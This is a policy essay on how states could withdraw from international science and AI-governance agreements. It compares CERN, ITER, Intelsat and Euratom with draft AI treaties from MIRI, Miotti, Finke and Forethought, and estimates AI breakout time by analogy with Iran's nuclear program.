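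A state that leaves and later rejoins would also have to pay. The convention requires any state that joins late to make a special contribution towards equipment the members have already bought, which reduces what the other members pay. It makes no exception for a state that helped to buy some of that equipment before it left. The council sets the amount by a two-thirds majority, so a government thinking of leaving cannot know in advance what its return would cost.

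Spain's experience also shows a limit of coexistence. CERN never stopped Spain from building a large laboratory at home, but Spain had not built one by the time it left, so that freedom was of little use.

### ITER and the host that cannot withdraw

The ITER agreement has seven parties: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom. It names Euratom as the "Host Party" and France, where the reactor stands, as the "Host State". Any party except the host party may withdraw, so Euratom can leave only when the agreement expires, after an initial 35 years, or if all seven parties agree to end it.

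France itself is not a party. The agreement applies to whatever territory the Euratom treaty covers, so a European country that leaves Euratom leaves ITER too, without using the withdrawal clause. Britain did so. France could in principle do the same, and the ban on withdrawal by the host party would not prevent it. France would still have a separate headquarters agreement with ITER, but the episode suggests that a treaty should bind the state that controls the site as well as any bloc that represents it. (No exit clause, of course, can prevent a host from seizing the site by force.)

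The six members of the ITER fusion project other than Euratom, the host, have been free to give notice of withdrawal since 2017, ten years after the agreement entered into force. Leaving would save them little, because a member that leaves still owes its full share of the construction cost. If it leaves once the reactor is running, it must also pay its share of the cost of dismantling it. After the experiments end, the reactor and the decommissioning fund pass to France.

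In return, the leaver keeps a good deal of knowledge. During membership, each party must license its ITER inventions to the others, free of charge and irrevocably, for publicly funded fusion research. ITER licenses its own inventions in the same way. These licences survive withdrawal under an annex on intellectual property. The main exception is a supplier's older trade secrets. ITER may use these to build and run the reactor, but the supplier need only make its best efforts to sell the members a licence or the finished part.

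ITER's terms make leaving expensive but are not designed to deprive a departing member of knowledge. It could therefore continue fusion research alone, with experience of making the components it had contributed. To build a comparable reactor, it would also have to make the parts the other members had supplied, while still paying for the reactor in France.

### Intelsat and the end of its near-monopoly

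The founders of Intelsat, which launched its first satellite in 1965, meant it to have no rivals. Their 1964 interim agreement, printed in Tractatenblad's *Agreement Establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), aimed at a "single global commercial communications satellite system". William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) reports that the interim terms ruled out separate regional systems and gave the United States 60.1% of the votes.

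European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they knew they lacked the technology. They accepted the best terms they could get, including a promise to renegotiate. They were in a stronger position by the time of the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973. Those agreements capped the American vote at 40% and created a procedure for setting up separate systems.

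Under that procedure, a member planning its own international satellites had to consult Intelsat's Assembly of Parties. The assembly considered whether the new system would be technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm. It had six months to reply and could only make recommendations, so a member could compete with Intelsat without leaving it. For domestic systems, the consultation covered only technical compatibility, and satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

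Leaving Intelsat was also easy. Once a member gave notice, it lost its vote and took on no new liabilities, but it still owed its share of contracts Intelsat had already authorised. Intelsat then valued the member's investment and paid it out over time, after deducting what the member owed. States that had belonged to the interim organisation but declined to join the permanent one received a similar payment, with interest.

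The Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice of its withdrawal from Intelsat on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to the United Nations treaty record. A state that withdrew lost its say and its future returns, but it might keep its telephone links as a customer, because Intelsat's board could set terms for selling capacity to telecommunications bodies outside the membership. A former member that wanted its own satellites could still get the inventions made for Intelsat, but it had to negotiate a price for the right to use them outside the Intelsat system.

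Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, as Forethought describes. Domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The members privatised it in 2001, and the amended treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), gives increased competition as the reason for moving the satellites to a private company. Intelsat could not forbid rivals, so its near-monopoly lasted only while rivals were too expensive or difficult to build.

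Positions in orbit proved hard to keep in common, because the right to use one has to be registered through a national government. After privatisation, the member states entrusted their shared positions to selected governments. The amended treaty binds such a government even if it leaves, until it has transferred the positions to another member. ITSO, the intergovernmental body that remains, still lists several lost positions in its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). In the latest case, the responsible government asked for the registration to be cancelled four days before stronger protections took effect, without having withdrawn from the organisation.

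### Euratom and the British exit

Britain left Euratom as a by-product of leaving the European Union. Article 50 covers both organisations, and the UK government's text of the withdrawal agreement records that the British notice of 29 March 2017 named both. *BREXATOM* (2019) observes that few people realised during the 2016 referendum how many sectors the exit would affect. Euratom had inspected all of Britain's civil nuclear sites since 1973, and Britain had to replace those inspections to reassure its suppliers.

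The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) transferred Euratom's formal ownership of the enriched uranium and plutonium in British civil use to whoever already had the right to use the material. Where the new owner was a European firm or government, Euratom kept its powers over the material, including the right to have it moved into supervised storage. Britain took over Euratom's inspection equipment in Britain and paid the value shown in the EU's 2020 accounts. It also remained responsible for spent fuel and radioactive waste that it had produced and that was in EU countries.

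Britain promised an inspection system as effective as Euratom's. It signed new inspection agreements with the IAEA on 7 June 2018, which the Council of the EU cites, and later signed a nuclear agreement with Euratom. The Euratom agreement covers trade, enrichment, research and the exchange of information, according to Lexaris' *Cooperation on the Safe and Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*.

Britain would have had to pay separately for research membership. The trade deal of December 2020 allowed it to rejoin Euratom's research programme and, through it, ITER, in return for a payment based mainly on the size of the British economy, plus a participation fee. In September 2023 Britain decided not to rejoin and announced up to £650 million for fusion research at home.

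Britain could continue alone after leaving Euratom because it already had reactors, a nuclear regulator and trained staff. It also had nearly four years to prepare after giving notice, because the old arrangements lasted until the end of 2020. A country that had relied on Euratom for its reactors, regulator and staff would have found it much harder to leave on the same legal terms.

### What an AI laboratory would have to settle

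The weights of trained models would be the hardest property to divide. Under ITER's rule, a departing member could keep using every model finished before it left. The rule does little harm to ITER's remaining members, because a state with the designs still has to build a reactor. A state with model weights and enough chips, however, can run the models immediately or train them further. A coexistence partnership might accept this, since other companies sell comparable models anyway. In a monopoly, the same rule would give the departing state a head start on what the treaty forbids. ITER also limits its technology to peaceful purposes, but once a state had left, such a promise would be as hard to verify as the one the EU proposed for the NPT in 2005.

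Intelsat paid a departing member for its investment. For an AI laboratory, this would work best if members had only used the models through a service and never held a copy. In MacAskill's treaty draft for Forethought, the project owns the weights. Each of the nine founders would hold one part of the encrypted weights, if this proves technically feasible, and two-thirds would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. A founder that left alone could not use its part. But if four founders left with their parts, the remaining five would fall short of the six needed to decrypt the weights. The exit terms would therefore have to require leavers to return their parts, or let the project issue new ones.

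The treaty would also have to specify what a member receives between notice and exit. A CERN-style notice period of one to two years could span several generations of models. The other members would be reluctant to share new models with a departing state, and that state would object to paying for models it could not use. Intelsat removed a departing member's vote as soon as it gave notice, but limited the notice period to three months.

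Returning staff also take knowledge with them. ITER owns inventions by its employees and seconded scientists, but its definition of intellectual property covers know-how only if it is documented, which excludes what people simply remember. Staff appointments last five years at most, though they may be renewable, so this knowledge can reach members long before any government decides to leave. An AI laboratory with the same appointment policy would give every member a reserve of people who had recently trained large models. That would reassure members who feared the agreement might collapse, but it would also shorten the breakout time of any member that wanted to defect. Long careers at one central site would have the opposite effects.

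The simplest rule for chips in a departing state's territory is the one in the British settlement, under which the state keeps the equipment and pays its book value. Cameras and measuring instruments are harmless to leave with a former member, but 100,000 AI chips may be most of what it needs for a forbidden training run. The state would also get the chips at a bargain price, because accountants write chips down each year even when nobody can buy replacements. The alternatives are to require the state to return the chips, which would rely on its compliance, or to have some means of disabling them remotely.

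A treaty can require a departing state to pay its remaining share, but collecting the money is harder. ITER's parties settle disputes by consultation and mediation, and go to arbitration only if they agree to it, so a state that refused to pay could hold out for a long time. Intelsat could collect more easily because it usually owed the departing member money and could deduct the debt. An AI laboratory could do something similar by collecting contributions in advance. It would also need a cut-off date for the costs a departing state must share. ITER's members share the cost of one agreed machine, but an AI laboratory would keep starting larger training runs, and few governments would promise to fund all of them after leaving. Intelsat's rule would therefore suit an AI laboratory better than ITER's, because it charges a departing member only for contracts authorised before it gave notice.

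### Where the comparison fails

None of the four bodies held a decisive military advantage. CERN and ITER exclude military work, and Intelsat's members kept their classified satellites separate. Forethought notes that American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military systems. Euratom never controlled Britain's nuclear weapons, and Britain had just as many after leaving. Spain, Taiwan and Britain could leave on civil terms partly because their departures did not make anyone else less safe.

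An AI laboratory could not separate civil from military work so neatly, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help to repair a network or attack one. The remaining members might see a departing state with a copy of the weights as a threat. The departing state might have even more to fear, since it would give up its vote over a system that its former partners could use against it. Both sides would then have reasons to ignore financial terms that worked well enough for satellites.

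MacAskill and Hadshar accept that military uses make an Intelsat for AI harder to achieve. They suggest limiting it to the five English-speaking countries among MacAskill's proposed founders, or giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. The second option would reduce what most members could take with them if they left, but it would also leave them with less to fall back on if the founders shut them out.

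## Withdrawal terms in draft AI agreements

CERN, ITER and Intelsat could let members leave on mostly financial terms because a former member was no threat to the others. An AI agreement has to allow for the possibility that a former member will be a threat. Four published texts deal with this differently.

Of the four, only MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would create a joint laboratory, and it has no withdrawal article. The other three would limit AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Finke recommends terms for ending such a limit. The longest text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that superintelligence,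 meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. The United States and China would adopt the agreement's fifteen articles first, and other countries could join later.

A limit on AI could eventually lead to a joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed restrictions. Miotti would have the parties negotiate to create an agency that would also research very powerful AI. Exit terms written for a ban could therefore later apply to members of a joint laboratory. Finke argues that if the limit could end only once a particular state took part in such a project, that state could keep everyone else under the limit by staying out.

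### Grounds for leaving and notice

Miotti's exit clause nearly copies Article X of the NPT, including the supreme-interests test and the duty to give reasons. Notice goes to the UN Secretary-General, who would keep the treaty's official records, and the withdrawal "will only take effect" six months after the notice arrives. The NPT's notice requirement is arguably only a promise, which a state could break by leaving at once. Under Miotti's wording, a state that tried this would remain a party for six months. But the clause has no rule for a state that suspends its notice on the last day, as North Korea did in 1993.

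Article XV of the MIRI draft uses the same grounds and requires 12 months' notice, four times the NPT's notice period. It does not require the departing state to give reasons or to notify the Security Council, so other governments would have no official explanation to dispute. The lack of an explanation matters less than it would under the NPT, because a state leaving the MIRI agreement has the same duties whatever its reasons.

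Finke recommends only four months' notice, based on a hypothetical emergency that would justify leaving. A state outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members want to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that a run at the limit needs roughly one large American data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt centre was 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, and Finke uses the shorter time.

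Arms control treaties use notice mainly to protect the states that remain, which benefit from a longer period. Finke's calculation protects the state that leaves, and for that state four months is the most it can afford. Suppose the outsider needs B months to build its data centre, the member takes D months to notice and give notice, the notice period is N months, and the member needs R months to prepare a data centre of its own. If the member may build while its notice runs, it keeps its lead only if

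D + max(N, R) ≤ B.

With B and N both at four months, the member must notice the construction and act on the first day. If the agreement also forbids building during the notice period, the condition becomes D + N + R ≤ B, and even a 12-month construction time would leave the member only eight months to detect the construction and complete its own building work. The recommendation therefore works best for a member that already has a large data centre. Finke acknowledges that the calculation depends on construction times staying the same and on members being unable to predict or prevent an outsider's growth.

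Finke would also end the whole agreement after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Because an extension needs agreement, a dissatisfied state could wait until the fifth year and refuse to extend, without having to cite an extraordinary event. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties might be enough to move to the next phase, which would deny this power to parties outside the group. Finke also warns that AI developers might use the time before a fixed end date to prepare for a rapid expansion.

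Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. In support, Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty is a poor example because it had an exit clause and Japan used it. Finke also makes a good argument for including a clause, which is that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

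Finke's reasoning implies that MacAskill's treaty needs a withdrawal clause, because China is not a founder and might never join. Without one, the general rules of treaty law apply. In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer counts at least thirteen articles of the Vienna Convention that govern termination and withdrawal when states have not negotiated their own terms. A member that wanted to leave without the consent of all the others would have to show that the treaty implied a right to withdraw. It might argue that the treaty is modeled on Intelsat, which let any member leave at short notice. The others could reply that the drafters knew about Intelsat's exit clause and did not copy it.

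MacAskill describes the treaty as an interim arrangement. Members would agree on definitive terms within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. If they signed in 2027 and AGI never arrived, they could spend 18 years without an exit article. A member could leave at the end of the interim period by declining to sign the definitive terms. By then, however, the project might have had AGI for five years, and a member with no comparable program would have little to bargain with. Members could add an exit article sooner by amendment, but only with American consent.

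### What a departing state hands over

The MIRI draft is the only one of the four with terms for disarming a state that leaves. During the 12-month notice period, the state must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to develop, train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also either move its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a foreign location approved by the agreement's governing council or make them permanently unusable.

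The rule applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A departing state would therefore lose the computers that its universities, hospitals and companies use for ordinary AI, as well as any that could train a frontier model. A state with a large chip industry, such as South Korea, would have to dismantle much of it.

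Members may keep such clusters in monitored facilities and use them to run existing models. The draft requires that a former member be unable to run any system above the agreement's thresholds. MIRI counts about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4, all above the 10^24 limit. Read literally, the draft would stop a former member from running models that the remaining members still use.

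Inspectors would already know where most of the chips were. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires each state to gather its clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. Removing the chips would then require transport and consent.

North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium plant when it announced its exit from the NPT under Article X. Article XV of the MIRI draft keeps the form of that article, but a state would regain its legal freedom after losing the means to use it, and would have less AI than it had as a member. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal provisions. They think barriers are necessary because one state's decision to leave and race for superintelligence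 could lead others to follow.

A state that wanted to build forbidden AI would have no reason to use this procedure. It would do better to expel the inspectors and keep its chips, or to finish a secret program before announcing anything, as the Iranian politician Ardestani recommended in the nuclear case. The procedure is more useful to a state that wants to leave for another reason, perhaps because it finds inspections intrusive, and wants to prove it is harmless. The draft notes that cooperation would help such a state avoid attack.

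Article XV does not make the removal of chips a condition of leaving. If a state still had its clusters after 12 months, it would have broken a promise, but its withdrawal might take effect anyway. Wording like Miotti's could fix this by delaying withdrawal until inspectors had certified the state. But the other members could then trap a state indefinitely by refusing to certify it.

Certification would also depend heavily on the chips, because the departing state would still have its experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that the number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. If a few dozen of those critical researchers lived in the departing state, inspectors could not remove their knowledge.

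The other three drafts do not require a departing state to hand anything over. Miotti's treaty bans the possession of models above the limit, so a state that had complied would leave without one. It could keep all its chips and data centres, because the treaty requires states to report large concentrations of advanced hardware but does not limit how much they have. Finke's recommendations do not cover equipment. A state that left MacAskill's project would lose its supply of new frontier chips but keep the chips it already had. Half of the project's own compute would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the draft has no rule for what happens to the compute in a founding country that leaves.

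### Enforcement after exit

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence. These may include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, a party should first use measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

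The article applies equally to members, former members and states that never joined, so leaving gives a state no protection. The draft also presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A former member could therefore expose itself to attack by training a commercial model with less than a tenth of the compute that GPT-4 required.

The legal basis for such an attack is weak. The parties can waive only their own right to retaliate against one another, not the rights of a state that has left. The draft relies on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and it would be hard to describe a training run as one. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006 as a precedent for action against a state that had withdrawn, but a coalition of governments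 lacks the Council's power to bind every UN member.

The enforcer changed between the two versions. The website draft for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an international agency with a 15-seat council, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. The council decides most questions by majority. In the later version, the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only when its members agree.

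Under the change, two governments would supervise a smaller country's departure, and that country would have no vote on the council. The two governments could also amend the agreement, including the exit article, without the other parties' consent. Unlike a party to the NPT, a country might join under one set of exit terms and face stricter ones when it wanted to leave.

The later version is much more favorable to the United States or China if either wants to leave. Intelsat took away a member's vote once it gave notice, but the draft does not, so a departing superpower could veto any council plan for its own chips. It could also use its veto when the council reviews a Protective Action. In practice, if one superpower left, the other would have to let it go or act alone, and a military strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues mention stronger technical measures,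 such as kill switches and chips that need regular approval from several countries, but leave them out of the draft.

The other texts provide much less enforcement. Finke assumes that members cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure and that the main consequence of a violation is damage to the state's reputation. A lawful withdrawal might not even damage its reputation. Miotti's treaty makes each state responsible for enforcement at home and leaves an international agency to later negotiations. Its parties would report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any action against itself.

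MacAskill's draft does not settle whether a state that has just left is "in good standing" and may keep trading in AI products. The United States could block a finding either way, so a former member's access to trade might remain uncertain for as long as the US government wanted.

### Whether a superpower would accept such terms

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, a reader called its withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked what superpower would sign them, since signing would give a body power that the government could never take back. The reader recalled that after the Second World War, the Soviet Union did not accept even a plan for the United States to give up its nuclear weapons to the United Nations.

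Scher replied that he had little confidence in the particular terms, since he was not an expert on withdrawal and governments would negotiate them at length. He thought the wider situation mattered more than the wording. The draft assumes that at least some world leaders are seriously worried about superintelligence and already keep AI chips away from states outside the agreement. Members can have chips and run existing models, while a state that refuses to join or later withdraws gets no chips or risks having the coalition disrupt its work. Scher therefore did not expect refusal or withdrawal to be very attractive.

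This is a good answer for countries that depend on others for chips, but the objection was about superpowers. The United States and China would lead the coalition that was supposed to deny them chips. If the United States left, China would have to persuade American allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to cut off their main military partner. However, the objection overstates how much power a superpower would give up under the later version. Each would have a veto on the council, so neither would have to submit to an independent body as it would have under the 15-seat version.

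The reader then asked why the United States would join an agreement proposed by China when it could accuse China of trying to slow America down. Scher's answer depends on both leaders already sharing the same fear. Later governments would have to share it too. A president who did not could inherit an obligation to dismantle American data centres before leaving the agreement, and might refuse to do so.

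### The clauses in a monopoly

MIRI's exit article would suit a monopoly better than the other texts would, because it would prevent a departing member from becoming a second frontier developer. Under a monopoly, members would already have closed their frontier programs, so a departing member would mainly hand over the chips it used to run the joint laboratory's models, along with any chipmaking equipment. It would also have to certify that it could not run dangerous AI, and this duty would presumably cover any copies of the laboratory's weights.

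If the leaver hosted one of the laboratory's data centres, the remaining members would have to move or disable their own equipment. The clause would be easy to enforce against New Zealand, but half the compute in MacAskill's project would be in the United States. If the United States left, the clause would require the other members to supervise the removal of those chips, which they could do only with American cooperation.

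Miotti's clause would not require a departing member to hand over anything. Once its six months were over, a member with many chips for running models could use them for training. A member without chips would also be free to start a program, but it would be unable to carry it out. No one would have treaty powers to stop either member. A monopoly on these terms could survive the departure of a small member but might collapse if a large one left.

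Finke's four-month notice would have much the same effect. The five-year term would be more disruptive, because one member's refusal to extend it could end the ban for everyone. The joint laboratory would still have its models, staff and data centres, while most members would have to start again. Those members would have good reason to extend the agreement even if they disliked it. A host state with large data centres on its territory could be much less worried about letting it expire.

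Under a worldwide monopoly, no outsider could reach the frontier, so Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. But members who objected to how the laboratory was run would also have the fewest alternatives under a monopoly.

### The clauses under coexistence

If national laboratories are uncapped, MIRI's exit article makes little sense. A departing state would have to give up data centres that it built at its own expense and could lawfully use for frontier training as a member, while American and Chinese companies outside the partnership continued as before. The bridge powers in Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint would also have no obvious enforcer, since neither the United States nor China would be a member. They could more reasonably ask a departing state to return chips that the partnership paid for and to delete the shared weights, though they could not verify the deletion.

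A supreme-interests test would also be unnecessary. A departing member would not be escaping any ban on training, so its partners would have little reason to make it show that an extraordinary event had occurred. The CERN and Intelsat rules suit this arrangement better. The missing exit article in MacAskill's text would also do less harm in an uncapped partnership, because the departing member's own laboratory could continue its work while the parties argued about unpaid contributions, which might take years.

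The choice of withdrawal clause matters more when an agreement includes a cap. Under Miotti's or Finke's terms, a national laboratory already working at the cap could prepare a larger run during the notice period and start it the day the notice expired. The remaining members would still be bound by the cap, but they would have their own laboratories and could give notice at the same time to avoid falling behind. The cap would probably collapse if any member left that the others regarded as a serious competitor.

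MIRI's terms would prevent this by removing the leaver's data centres, but they would also remove the fallback that makes coexistence attractive to cautious governments. A milder clause could let the leaver keep its chips if it agreed to the cap and inspections for some years after leaving. The other members would have to enforce that promise against a state with a working frontier laboratory.

| Draft | Grounds and notice | What a leaver hands over | Enforcement after exit | In a monopoly | Under coexistence |
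|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | Supreme interests; 12 months | Larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or proof that they no longer work | Any party, by force if necessary; the United States and China review | Prevents a second frontier developer, but hard to enforce against a superpower | Takes away national laboratories that members could lawfully run |
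| Finke | Extraordinary events; 4 months; the agreement ends after 5 years unless the parties extend it | Nothing | Mainly reputation | One refusal to extend can end the ban for everyone | A laboratory at the cap can exceed it after 4 months |
| MacAskill's draft for Forethought | No exit article; general treaty law applies | No exit rule; the project owns its models | Loss of AI trade if the leaver is not in good standing | Lawful exit is uncertain, and the United States can block an amendment | Disputes mostly concern money |
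| Miotti | Supreme interests; 6 months | Nothing | No treaty body yet; Security Council in serious cases | A leaver with enough chips can start training after 6 months | A laboratory at the cap can exceed it after 6 months |

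## Breakout time for frontier AI

The draft AI agreements with withdrawal clauses require between four and twelve months' notice, and the NPT requires three. Whether these periods are long enough depends on how soon a departing state could train its own frontier model. Governments have long asked a similar question about Iran and nuclear weapons, and have answered it by estimating breakout time.

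### One bomb's worth of uranium

Breakout time, in its usual nuclear sense, is the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the standard quantity as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how good they are, and how much partly enriched uranium it has stockpiled.

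The stockpile matters more than one might expect. In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Centrifuges have to remove about 135 of the other 139 atoms to reach 20% purity, but only about four more to reach 90%, which is weapons grade. The Arms Control Association estimates that reaching 20% takes about 90% of the work needed for weapons grade.

The measure doesn't include the time needed to build a weapon. A state with enough uranium gas must still turn it into metal, shape the metal into a core, surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the device on a missile. In 2022, American officials thought Iran would need about a year for the steps up to a testable device. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated two years for the whole project, while the top American general said "several months" in 2023. The estimates may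 differ because this work is easier to hide than enrichment and harder to measure.

The estimates also assume that Iran would use the plants it had declared to inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes this as unlikely, because inspectors would almost certainly notice. If Iran used a secret plant instead, outsiders could not calculate the breakout time.

### How the Iran deal used the measure

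In the 2015 nuclear deal, six world powers offered Iran sanctions relief in return for limits on its nuclear program. Breakout time gave negotiators a common unit for limits that were otherwise hard to compare. A larger uranium stockpile or more centrifuges would shorten breakout time, so negotiators could trade a looser limit on one for a tighter limit on the other. The deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium gas at 3.67% purity and 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. Together these limits kept breakout time at about a year and would have done so for at least ten years.

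The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that American intelligence expected a complete weapon to take about one year, because enrichment and work on the weapon would each take about a year and could go on at the same time.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and its breakout time fell from months to days.

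| Date | Estimated time to enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the 2015 deal | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| Early 2023 | About 12 days |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |
| October 2026 | Unclear |

The 12-day estimate comes from Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official whose testimony to Congress KEYT reported. The previous year's estimate was one week, but Iran had not slowed down since then. Officials were probably making slightly different assumptions, and a difference of a few days hardly matters at this scale.

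For at least three years, Iran was within about two weeks of having the material for a bomb, but neither the IAEA nor American intelligence found that it was building one. Breakout time measures what a state could do, not whether it will do it. Returning to the deal would not have restored Iran's old breakout time. American officials expected it to be less than a year even then, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and would keep that knowledge.

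In June 2025, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% purity when the bombing began. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to confirm where the stockpile is.

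Since then, American estimates have been of the time Iran would need to build a finished weapon. In May 2026 Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that this was three to six months before the 2025 strikes and nine months to a year after them, and that two months of renewed war in 2026 had not changed the estimate. The 2025 bombing thus delayed a weapon by only about six months, because it wrecked machines but left the uranium and many of the people. David Albright, the former inspector, told Reuters that knowledge cannot be bombed but know-how can be destroyed, meaning that Israel's killing of leading scientists had made an Iranian bomb less certain to work.

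### The steps to a frontier model

For AI, breakout time would run from a state's decision to break out until it has a trained and tested model of the forbidden kind. This is closer to the time Iran needs to finish a weapon than to the time it needs to produce the uranium for one. A state breaking out with AI would have one advantage over a new nuclear state, because it could run as many copies of a single trained model as its chips allow. A new nuclear state would want several bombs, since a single untested one is a poor deterrent.

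| Step | Symbol | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips | c | At once |
| Build and power a site | b | At once |
| Assemble staff | s | At once |
| Recover the methods | m | When the staff are in place |
| Train the model | t | When chips, site and methods are ready |
| Test it | e | When training ends |

A state can order chips, put up a building and hire researchers in the same month. Training has to wait for whichever of these takes longest, and testing has to wait for training. If each symbol stands for a number of months, then

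breakout time = max(c, b, s + m) + t + e.

The "max" means that the slowest preparation alone determines breakout time. If a state needs 18 months to build a data centre and 12 months to rebuild its research team, a treaty that extends the rebuilding to 17 months gives the other members no extra time.

The formula is a simplification. Chips arrive in batches, and a state in a hurry would start training on the first batch, which would shorten breakout time. But researchers recover methods mostly by experiment, which takes chips, so a state with none cannot do all of this work while it waits for its building, and this would lengthen breakout time.

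Training time depends on how large a model the treaty forbids. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision usual in training. In practice it achieves perhaps 40% of that, or about 10^21 FLOP in a month. Training time in months is therefore the size of the run in FLOP divided by the product of 10^21 and the number of chips. The consortium paper by Hausenloy and colleagues sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would reach in a month. Those chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Reaching MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP in a month would take a million chips.

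Under the low limit, almost any country with a decent computing centre could break the rule within weeks. The breach would pose little threat, since the model would be far behind the joint laboratory's. A breakout time means little without a statement of which model the state is trying to build.

### How long each step takes in 2026

Other states have most control over the supply of chips, which few countries can make. Even China, which has its own chip designers and factories, is short of chips. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years.

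Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes an example of what a state can do with domestic chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts (MW) for its computers and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore have the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s, and could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in less than a month.

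The best-known fast build is the first Colossus, in Memphis. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company built it in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92. The same page gives 276 days from breaking ground to full size, two months more than the sum of those figures. xAI moved into a disused Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, so 122 days is quick, but not extraordinary, for a builder who already has a roof.

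Starting from bare ground takes longer. Bisnow reports that Colossus 2 reached 200 MW in six months, while comparable sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months. Epoch AI found a range of 1 to 3.6 years to reach a full gigawatt among the American sites it followed, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection. Finke's four-month notice period allows for the fastest build, which is right for a treaty that has to withstand the worst case. But few governments could match xAI, which had American contractors, American chips and an existing factory building.

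Staff and methods are harder to quantify. The best evidence is the gap between the United States and China. Finke, citing 2026 data, puts American models about seven months ahead, and Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up about six months after an American pause. If China paused as well, they think the next closest country would need a couple of years. A skilled follower with chips thus seems to need about half a year to work out what the leader has done. This is only a rough guide, because China's teams never stopped working, and it doesn't cover how quickly a closed laboratory loses its skill.

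Training runs last months by developers' choice. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site could do 23 runs of that size every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Laboratories have mostly used such capacity to train larger models and run more experiments. A state short of chips can make up for it by training for longer, although a year-long run will probably produce a model that is already out of date.

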